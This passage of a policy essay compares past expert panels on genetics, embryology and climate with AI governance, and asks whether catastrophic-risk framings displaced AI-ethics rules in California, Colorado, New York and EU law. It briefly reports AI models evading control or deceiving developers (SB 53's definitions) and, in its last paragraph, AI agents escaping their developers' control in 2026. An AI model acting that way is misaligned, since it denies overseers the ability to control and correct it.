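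*Adapt or perish?* puts the share of NIH's genome research budget that went to ethics at between 3 and 5 per cent, and *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* notes that Congress required at least 5 per cent. This funding made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics.

Calling the subject "implications" took for granted that scientists would read the genome and directed attention to what would follow. The programme invited proposals from social scientists, ethicists and lawyers. *We have never been ELSI researchers* lists the four subjects they concentrated on at first: privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and education. These subjects did not include whether the genome project was the best use of the money.

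The programme's goals did include developing policy options, and the best evidence of its influence concerns insurance. In 1995 its working group and a national breast cancer initiative recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information against people. Congress restricted the practice in group health insurance the following year. In 2008 it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurers and employers but not life insurers. The programme's researchers had documented the problem and drafted remedies long before this law passed. But patients' groups also lobbied for it, and the thirteen-year gap makes it hard to tell how much the programme contributed.

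The ethics programme had much less power over decisions inside the genome project. In 1991 NIH applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody yet knew. Watson, the project's director, objected and resigned the next year. The argument was between him and the head of NIH, and the programme's budget did not give anyone in it a veto.

Scholars disagree about what the money achieved. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) credits it with creating a global field of study. Dolan works at a centre for that field, but nobody seriously doubts that the field grew. Others ask whether researchers funded by a genetics agency will choose questions that the agency finds comfortable. Both can be true, since a protected budget makes it easier to publish criticism but also easier for scientists to regard ethics as somebody else's job.

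A government could reserve a share of its own AI spending in the same way. However, the Human Genome Project was mostly a public programme with a single budget from which to reserve a percentage, at least until a private competitor appeared in 1998. Companies do most of the spending on advanced AI. If they paid for the ethics research themselves, they could also stop paying for it, as some of Google's ethics staff have experienced.

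### How bioethicists replaced theologians

The sociologist John Evans has argued that ethics experts can narrow a debate too. He studied how people wrote about human genetic engineering between 1958 and 1995, and looked closely at two commissions that wrote about it, one set up by the US government and one by the United Methodist Church. In his summary for the Louisville Institute, *Playing God?*, he reported that theological arguments and some secular ones had become marginal.

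Evans calls a debate "thick" when people argue about ends, such as whether parents should choose their children's traits at all, and "thin" when they take the ends for granted and argue about means. Doctors and parents want to prevent disease, so the thin questions are whether a treatment is safe and whether the patient has consented.

In Evans's account, scientists and theologians argued about which goals to pursue in the 1960s, when both addressed the public directly. Government bodies then took over more of the decisions. Officials wanted reasons they could apply to many cases and defend to people of any religion or none, and professional bioethicists offered a short list of principles, such as respecting people's choices and avoiding harm. Those who could argue in these terms got the commission seats and the grants, and theologians who wanted a hearing had to restate their arguments in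 the same terms.

The President's Commission that reported on gene splicing in 1982 is a good example of this separation. Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders had written to President Carter in 1980 to warn that people might use genetic engineering to play God. The commission's executive director was Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had lectured the scientists at Asilomar. The commissioners took the phrase "playing God" seriously but concluded that it expressed a need for caution and gave no reason to stop. The federal DNA committee later drew up a list of points for doctors who proposed gene therapy. Most of the points were about risks, benefits, the choice of patients and consent.

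According to Ritola's review of *Playing God?*, Evans criticises two simpler explanations for why the debate grew thinner, which are that more kinds of people joined it and that broad historical change caused it. If society had merely become less religious, secular arguments that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences should have survived, but Evans found that they had declined too. This is good evidence for his view, though the two declines were not independent, because religious advocates had often used those arguments.

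One objection is that a public commission's reasoning should be thin, because if Catholics and atheists must live under the same rule, a reason both can accept is better than a deeper one that only half of them believe. CBHD's *Saving God?* (2015) notes that some bioethicists celebrate religion's disappearance from the debate as a triumph of rationality, while other prominent ones regret it. Evans could reply that "patients should choose" is also a contested belief, and looks neutral only because the profession has agreed on it.

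The Council on Bioethics, which President Bush appointed in 2001, is a problem for his explanation. Its chairman was Leon Kass, who had discussed the new genetics with Berg in 1970. The council was a government body, yet it argued at length about dignity, human nature and the purposes of medicine, so state authority does not always produce thin debate. The president who chose the members seems to have mattered at least as much. Critics accused Bush of stacking the council, and in 2009 President Obama replaced it with a commission that he wanted to be more practical.

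The parallel with AI is partial. Europe's High-Level Expert Group turned its members' values into seven requirements and a checklist, which resembles the bioethicists' principles. But no profession has won control of AI ethics as bioethicists did in medicine, and no group in AI had the centuries of public authority that theologians lost. The thinning Evans describes could also affect AI safety. Its early writers asked what kind of future people should want, while many of their successors measure whether a model can break into a computer.

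### The Warnock Committee

Britain's best-known inquiry of this kind covered both safety and ethics. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived outside the body, the government set up a committee on human fertilisation and embryology. It asked the committee to consider the social, ethical and legal implications when recommending policies and safeguards. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and her fifteen colleagues included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren.

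Three members opposed all research on human embryos, and others objected to creating embryos for research. They published their dissents with the main report in 1984. The majority recommended that researchers should need a licence and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point the first trace of the future body appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

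Even this committee declined to say when a human embryo becomes a person, and asked instead how people ought to treat it. The biological evidence supported fourteen days as a reasonable limit but did not require it. Warnock argued that having a definite number mattered most, because everyone can count days.

Parliament put the licensing system and the fourteen-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, and kept both when it revised the Act in 2008. The regulator's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher. No AI advisory body has yet had such a direct and lasting effect on law.

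The committee's mixed membership may not fully explain its influence. In 1985 a large majority of the MPs who voted supported a private member's bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body, campaigned in Parliament and began to call the embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo". This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, and opponents complained that biologists had invented the word to win an argument. By 1990 MPs had changed their minds. Warnock had given the campaigners a compromise to defend, but Parliament might have ignored the committee's report without six years of lobbying.

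It would be hard to find an equivalent for AI of the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. Fourteen days of development is the same limit in any laboratory, whereas a limit on the computing power used to train a model becomes outdated as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less. Britain was also able to license a small number of clinics and laboratories within its borders, but people in Britain use AI models that companies train abroad.

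### Three kinds of climate expert

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research without recommending policies. It has three working groups. The first covers the physical science of climate, the second covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third covers mitigation, which mainly means cutting emissions. On flooding, for example, the first group assesses research on how much heavier rain has become, the second on who loses their homes and whether flood walls would help, and the third on what it would cost to burn less coal.

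The remit is set before authors are chosen. According to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*, governments approved the outlines of the next three reports at a meeting in China in early 2025, and author nominations could begin only after that. Scientists help draft such outlines, so governments do not simply impose them. Still, a specialist whose subject is missing from the outline has little chance of being selected.

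No working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has ethics as its main subject, so ethical questions come up in groups devoted to other subjects. In 1995 economists working on the costs of climate change valued lives according to what people could pay to reduce their risks. A death in a rich country therefore counted for many times more than one in a poor country. Delegates from developing countries objected, and governments distanced themselves from the figures in their summary. The method was standard among economists, and people outside the profession had to insist that it was also a moral choice. By 2014 philosophers were helping to write the mitigation group's chapter on ethics and economics.

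The governments could do this because they approve each summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that this gives member states a sense of ownership over the content. A government that has agreed to every sentence finds it harder to dismiss the findings later. The panel's first report, in 1990, helped countries negotiate the climate convention they signed in 1992, though emissions continued to rise.

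Critics of the approval process say it lets governments remove what they dislike. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reports that, in negotiations over a 2023 summary, Finland wanted to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. Merner (2025), who attended the meeting in China, describes in *Delays and Disagreements* how delegates weakened scientific language. Merner works on climate litigation for a campaigning organisation, but the account is consistent with an earlier dispute. In 2014, delegates fought over how to group countries in the mitigation summary, and figures that broke down emissions by countries' income stayed in the full report but not in the summary.

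Katharine Mach and her colleagues looked for wider effects by comparing drafts and final versions of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014. According to Carnegie Science, they found that review usually lengthened the text but could shorten it on very sensitive subjects. In the summary they followed from start to finish, most of the changes came before the final session. Mach's co-author Chris Field, who had co-chaired the group that wrote one of the summaries, called the approval process "a little jewel" (Inside Climate News, *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*). The study is reassuring about clarity, but counting words is a poor way to measure the importance of what was removed.

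A newer study by Galiani and colleagues suggests the opposite. They had three language models score IPCC texts and found that the summaries for policymakers were more extreme than the technical summaries behind them. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, treats this as the first evidence that the panel amplifies the science. But authors have to leave findings out of a shorter summary, and they will tend to keep the ones that worry them most. Isolating the effect of governments would require scoring both the draft that entered the final session and the text that came out. Governments could delete a sentence about fossil fuels from a summary that is otherwise more alarming than its sources.

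The IPCC's three working groups are a doubtful model for AI because they follow a single chain from cause to effect to response. Experts on clouds and experts on floods do not compete to define the problem. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often do, so giving each field its own group could make their disagreement permanent. Climate scientists can also measure temperature themselves, while AI researchers often depend on companies for data. An IPCC assessment takes five years or more, during which several generations of AI models come and go. Governments do not approve the findings of the UN's AI panel, so the panel avoids line-by-line bargaining, but no government has agreed to what it finds.

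### Expectations that failed

In genetics, subjects left out of an influential panel's remit did not drop out of policy, although the disputes over AI might suggest they would. A treaty covered weapons, and gene therapy went back to the same federal committee. The organisers of Asilomar did control the order in which governments dealt with these subjects and, for some years, which experts governments heard.

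Berg expected laypeople to misunderstand the science, and some activists hoped laypeople would restrain it. Both were mostly wrong. The Cambridge board added a few precautions, the wider federal committee presided over looser rules, and the Warnock Committee allowed research that some of its own members thought wrong. If these cases are a guide, putting more ethicists or members of the public on an AI panel will not reliably make its advice stricter. It may make people more willing to accept the advice, as Wald accepted a decision he had campaigned against.

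The wording of the remit had a more consistent effect. The Cambridge board saw the philosophical questions but left them alone because nobody had asked it to answer them, while the Warnock Committee discussed ethics because the government had told it to. The two could easily have behaved alike, since residents angry enough to stop research at Harvard might have ignored their instructions. But the comparison rests on two committees in different countries. According to Jasanoff, Americans trust sound science, as the pesticide regulators she describes knew, while the British trust people of proven judgement. Warnock was such a person, and a committee with the same remit and members might have had less success in Washington.

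Ethical advice also had more effect when someone had the power to turn it into a rule. The genome programme had a guaranteed income but depended on Congress, which did not pass the programme's main law until 2008. The Warnock Committee had almost no budget, but the government that had asked for its advice could put a bill before Parliament. On this evidence, an AI ethics panel with a modest budget and a minister obliged to answer it would be better placed than one with a generous research fund.

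## Whether the framings have changed policy

Since 2023 several governments have set up units to test for catastrophic risks from AI. Over the same period, important rules against biased software have been delayed, greatly weakened or repealed before they took effect. Attention to catastrophic risk may have caused these setbacks, but at least three other explanations would also fit this record.

| Hypothesis | What happened, if it is right | What the record should contain |
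|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | AI safety took money, staff and legislative time from AI ethics | Fairness rules shrink where safety rules grow, and do better where safety advocates are weak |
| Reinforcement | Worry about one kind of harm made people worry about AI in general | Both kinds of rule grow together, often with the same supporters |
| Override | Governments put security or competitiveness ahead of both | Rules that burden industry weaken whichever harm they address, while work that security agencies value survives |
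| Ratification | Officials had already decided, and panels lent the decision expert backing | The main recommendations appear in bills or speeches before the panel meets |

### The distraction argument

The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller describe it, is that focusing on unlikely but enormous dangers draws talent, money and attention away from harm that AI is already doing, much of it to marginalised groups. Justice for those groups is then delayed until the speculative dangers have been dealt with. The worry is older than ChatGPT. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence made wonderful stories, but that being easy to talk about did not make it the greatest risk.

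The strongest version of the argument is that ministers, committees and research funders have limited time and money, and give catastrophe more of both than the evidence justifies. On this view, they do so because catastrophe is dramatic and because a rule about future models costs most companies nothing today. Meanwhile, later action cannot undo the harm to someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit this year. Governments can therefore do damage by always dealing with future risks first, even if the worry about those risks is reasonable. The argument does not depend on catastrophe being impossible or on anyone being insincere.

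*Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a rough guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so roughly one flight in ten million goes badly wrong. Price thought the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species should be no higher than that. Critics who dismiss the danger therefore need to be almost certain they are right, and he doubted that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that certain.

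One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a terrible enough outcome. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

His principle is a good reason for governments not to ignore catastrophe, but it doesn't settle how much they should spend on it or what they should give up in exchange, which is what the distraction argument is about. Price acknowledged that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason to deal with both kinds of risk together, partly because decisions made now will limit what people can do later. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further. It accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but argues that people should normally presume it doesn't. Where an experiment is possible, its results would be better evidence than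 this presumption.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed only in topic.

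Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If the distraction argument holds for public opinion, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, lower than people who read nothing did.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024 |
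|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

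Only the fall of 0.42 in May favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June study did not replicate it. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.18 to +0.40 for the June estimate. That interval rules out a fall as large as May's among the Americans in the June sample. However, half of May's participants were British, and each rated one statement about immediate risks instead of several, so the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing.

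Sympathy for AI safety is unlikely to explain the findings. According to the blog post, Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when announcing the findings.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about budgets or legislation, because people can rate every concern higher at once. Suppose a legislator's concern about biased hiring software rises from 6 to 7 out of 10, while her concern about losing control of AI rises from 4 to 8. If her committee has time for only one AI bill this year, she will switch from the hiring bill to one about control of AI. Her survey answers would still count as reinforcement, because both ratings rose, even though the new bill crowded out the hiring bill.

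The public may not be the audience that matters either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners at three advocacy and communications organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have never produced a lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Yet Britain set up an institute to study catastrophic risk without any such movement, because a prime minister and his advisers were interested. An experiment on officials who had to divide a fixed budget would test the distraction argument better.

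### Comparing public money

Few governments publish figures that allow a fair comparison of spending on the two fields. Britain launched its Taskforce with about eleven times as much money as its ethics centre, but neither sum was a yearly budget. The American testing centre has a known budget, but no matching figure exists for federal work on AI and civil rights. Equality regulators, data protection authorities and courts deal with unfair algorithms, but their accounts rarely show how much time they spend on AI. Counting only units with "AI" or "ethics" in their titles therefore understates what governments spend on present harms.

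Even a large gap would not prove that safety work had displaced ethics work. If it had, the ethics centre should have shrunk as the Taskforce grew. The centre's staff grew slightly over the following year, though some worked on the safety summit and the government later split up the centre. A budget document showing that officials cut ethics work to pay for model testing would be far better evidence than the eleven-to-one ratio.

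### What four laws require

Laws are easier to compare because their texts specify which harms count. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the clearest case. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition does not cover unfair treatment such as an algorithm wrongly rejecting job applicants, even if it affects a million people.

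New York's RAISE Act also targets frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described it, while it was still a bill, as a way to have companies publish safety protocols for the most severe risks. AI Law Tracker lists the Act's start date as 1 January 2027. That date may be unreliable, because in July 2026 the site still listed a Colorado statute that legislators had repealed in May.

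| Law | Main duties | Harm addressed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Control the system's risks; some users must assess its effect on rights | Injury, discrimination and other violations of rights | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Large-scale harm, possibly including discrimination | Applies |
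| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Catastrophe | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols | The most severe risks | Enacted, due to start in January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes, offer human review | Wrong or unexplained decisions about individuals | Enacted, due to start in January 2027 |

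Duties about dangerous models have mostly survived, while those about unfair decisions have been delayed or weakened. This is consistent with safety concerns crowding out ethics concerns. But before the delay, EU legislators added duties of both kinds to the AI Act without having to choose between them. The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. By the time the Act passed in 2024, legislators had added both these rules and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

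Colorado's experience fits crowding out even less well. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis complained about the law's complexity when he signed it, industry campaigned against it, and Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

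The new law protects the same people from the same kinds of decision, but less strongly. California had meanwhile weakened a law on catastrophic risk in much the same way, so none of this was a victory for AI safety.

| | California: dangerous models | Colorado: unfair decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original measure | SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 | SB 24-205, which Polis signed in 2024 but wanted changed |
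| What it demanded | Reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, a way to shut models down, outside audits | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, risk management, impact assessments |
| What the governor did next | Asked three academic and policy leaders for a report | Convened a working group |
| What the replacement demands | Disclosure of safety plans and serious incidents | Notices, explanations and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

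In both states, a duty to prevent harm became mainly a duty to disclose information, which override predicts and crowding out does not. There is also some support for ratification, since each governor had publicly objected to the stronger measure before appointing advisers. Colorado House Democrats said their bill enacted many of the task force's recommendations, but the task force had originated with a governor who wanted lighter rules.

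California's law, SB 53, may have started sooner than Colorado's because it had fewer opponents. Its strictest parts apply only to the very few frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Colorado's law, with some exemptions, covers anyone doing business in the state who uses automated decision-making software to make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or insurance. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, was still contesting the details in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on its behalf for another year before the rules apply. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules. A rule on catastrophe would probably meet similar resistance if every employer had to follow it.

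### From a recommendation to a statute

SB 53 is a rare case in which expert advice can be traced into law. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for a report on generative AI. Their group included people from both AI safety and AI ethics. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her work on AI systems that fail to function, was among the writers, and Yoshua Bengio reviewed the draft. Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on frontier models because they understood the governor's request that way. They left out AI's effects on work and the environment.

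The final report appeared on 17 June 2025. Among other things, it recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release, as regulators already require for medical complications and equipment failures. On 9 July Senator Scott Wiener, who had written both bills, announced amendments to SB 53. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments would write the group's recommendations into law. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) matched the report to the bill point by point. The report had proposed a system that "combines mandatory developer reporting with voluntary user reporting". The bill required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and allowed members of the public to report one too. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

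The dates and wording suggest that the advice produced the provision, but proving this would require showing that earlier proposals lacked the provision and that legislators would not have added it anyway. Mandatory reporting does not meet the first condition, because SB 1047 had already included a requirement that developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The advice is more likely to have produced the reporting channel for the public. Wiener's working drafts, or testimony from his staff about where the idea came from, could settle the question.

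Legislators also left out some of the report's advice. Its sixth principle names three "key instruments to increase transparency": whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. SB 53 repeats the sentence in its opening findings but omits third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill had required independent audits from 2030, and the committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opposition. Large developers must still disclose how much outsiders helped assess their models, but they do not have to involve any.

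SB 53 also left out some of the advice most useful to AI ethics. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose more about how people use models after release, partly so that others could find out where AI causes harm. Developers averaged 15 per cent for openness on this subject, the lowest score for any area in the index the group used. SB 53 does not require companies to publish this information. Its incident reporting is also narrower than the group proposed, because an incident generally has to involve death, injury, catastrophic damage or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. The law's framing is therefore closer to Wiener's earlier bill than to the experts' report.

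The report may have mattered more as political cover. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that it may have signalled to Wiener that he could try again. Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions. He signed SB 53, which has the same limit. Either the experts changed his mind about scope or he had cared more about something else, such as the burden on companies. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first serious offence involving a model trained on $100 million of computing, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

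New York's legislators were considering their own frontier AI bill before the Californian panel finished its report. A state could evidently pass a broadly similar law without the panel.

### What else was happening

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made politicians more interested in AI of every kind. Concern about bias and about catastrophe could both have risen afterwards without either helping the other, so the growth in rules addressing each is weak evidence that the two framings reinforce each other. The AI incidents of 2026 gave governments a reason to act specifically on loss of control, and that reason did not depend on safety researchers persuading them.

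Elections and lobbying make override hard to separate from ordinary politics. EPIC describes Colorado's original law as a prime target of the Trump administration. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 had been the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists and had worried politicians such as Nancy Pelosi. The effects of lobbying could also look like crowding out. If companies fight fairness rules harder because those rules affect more of their customers, safety rules will advance while fairness rules stall, even though neither research community has taken anything from the other.

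Rivalry with China gives governments another reason to keep testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, while sparing companies costly regulation. This helps explain why Britain and the United States both kept security testing when they dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. It is a weaker explanation of why the British institute also funds alignment research.

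Comparing American states would remove some of these complications, since they all experienced ChatGPT, the same federal elections and the same rivalry with China. Legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills across a large majority of states in 2024. A researcher could check whether fairness bills failed more often in legislatures that were also debating frontier models, after controlling for the size of the local technology industry. If they did, crowding out would be much more plausible. Colorado's example is no substitute for such a study. In the session that weakened the state's AI law, the legislature also passed an act on chatbot safety but shelved three bills to limit police access to identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

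### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Researchers who disagree about which risks matter most can still support the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended that they use what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not first agree on where rights come from. Stix and Maas thought the method suits urgent problems and disagreements that are unlikely to be settled soon.

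Stix and Maas suggested disinformation as one area for cooperation. People worried about present harms want to stop the use of AI to deceive voters, while those worried about the distant future want a society that can still think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive. Both could support the same rule. Stix and Maas also suggested cooperation on military AI, on norms for publishing risky research and on tools that let authorities manipulate what people believe.

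In "Bridging the Gap", Stix and Maas argued that policymakers may treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups, and that the chance to influence AI policy would shrink as positions hardened. Stix had seen some of this first-hand, since she was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group while writing the paper. But they assume that a united community has more influence, and support this with only three historical cases.

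In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley oversimplified a complicated subject, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to involve politicians in governing the technology responsibly. In arms control, American scientists and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. This is Stix and Maas's best example, though both governments also had their own reasons for wanting a treaty.

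Their third case, the Asilomar conference, is a poor example of uniting people who disagree about what the problem is. Its organisers united molecular biologists around laboratory safety by leaving out the more divisive subjects.

SB 53 is a better test. Its supporters included AI safety groups, trade unions, other civil society organisations and Anthropic, who did not all want the same thing from it. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) mentions CalCompute, the law's planned public computing service for researchers, first and AI safety standards second. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the bill "a triumph for transparency and trust" in a statement published by the California State Senate. The 14-member consortium that designs CalCompute has three seats for labour organisations and three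 for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. A union could therefore support the law to give its members access to decisions about AI, and a safety group could support it to get incident reports.

The coalition's breadth alone does not explain its success, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also included CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The 2025 bill imposed fewer requirements on companies, and by then Newsom could cite a report from his own experts.

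The clearest failure is the 2023 call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI. Roytburg and Miller cite its broad support as a sign that the two fields share a distrust of unrestrained development, but the largest companies carried on. Its supporters formed a looser alliance than those behind SB 53, and some prominent ethics researchers criticised the letter that launched it. The call also asked companies to give up far more than SB 53 did, and its supporters had no bill that a legislature could pass. It failed because nobody with the power to impose a pause wanted one. The demand was fairly specific, so it avoided the problem Stix and Maas had warned about, that agreement on vague principles achieves little.

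Stix and Maas acknowledged that settling quickly on one policy may end a discussion that would have led to a better one. Those who supported SB 53 mainly because of present harms got a public computing project and some transparency, but no protection from discrimination. Discussion of catastrophic risk, at least, continued, and in November 2026, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control, California officials recommended the independent testing that legislators had removed from the bill a year earlier.
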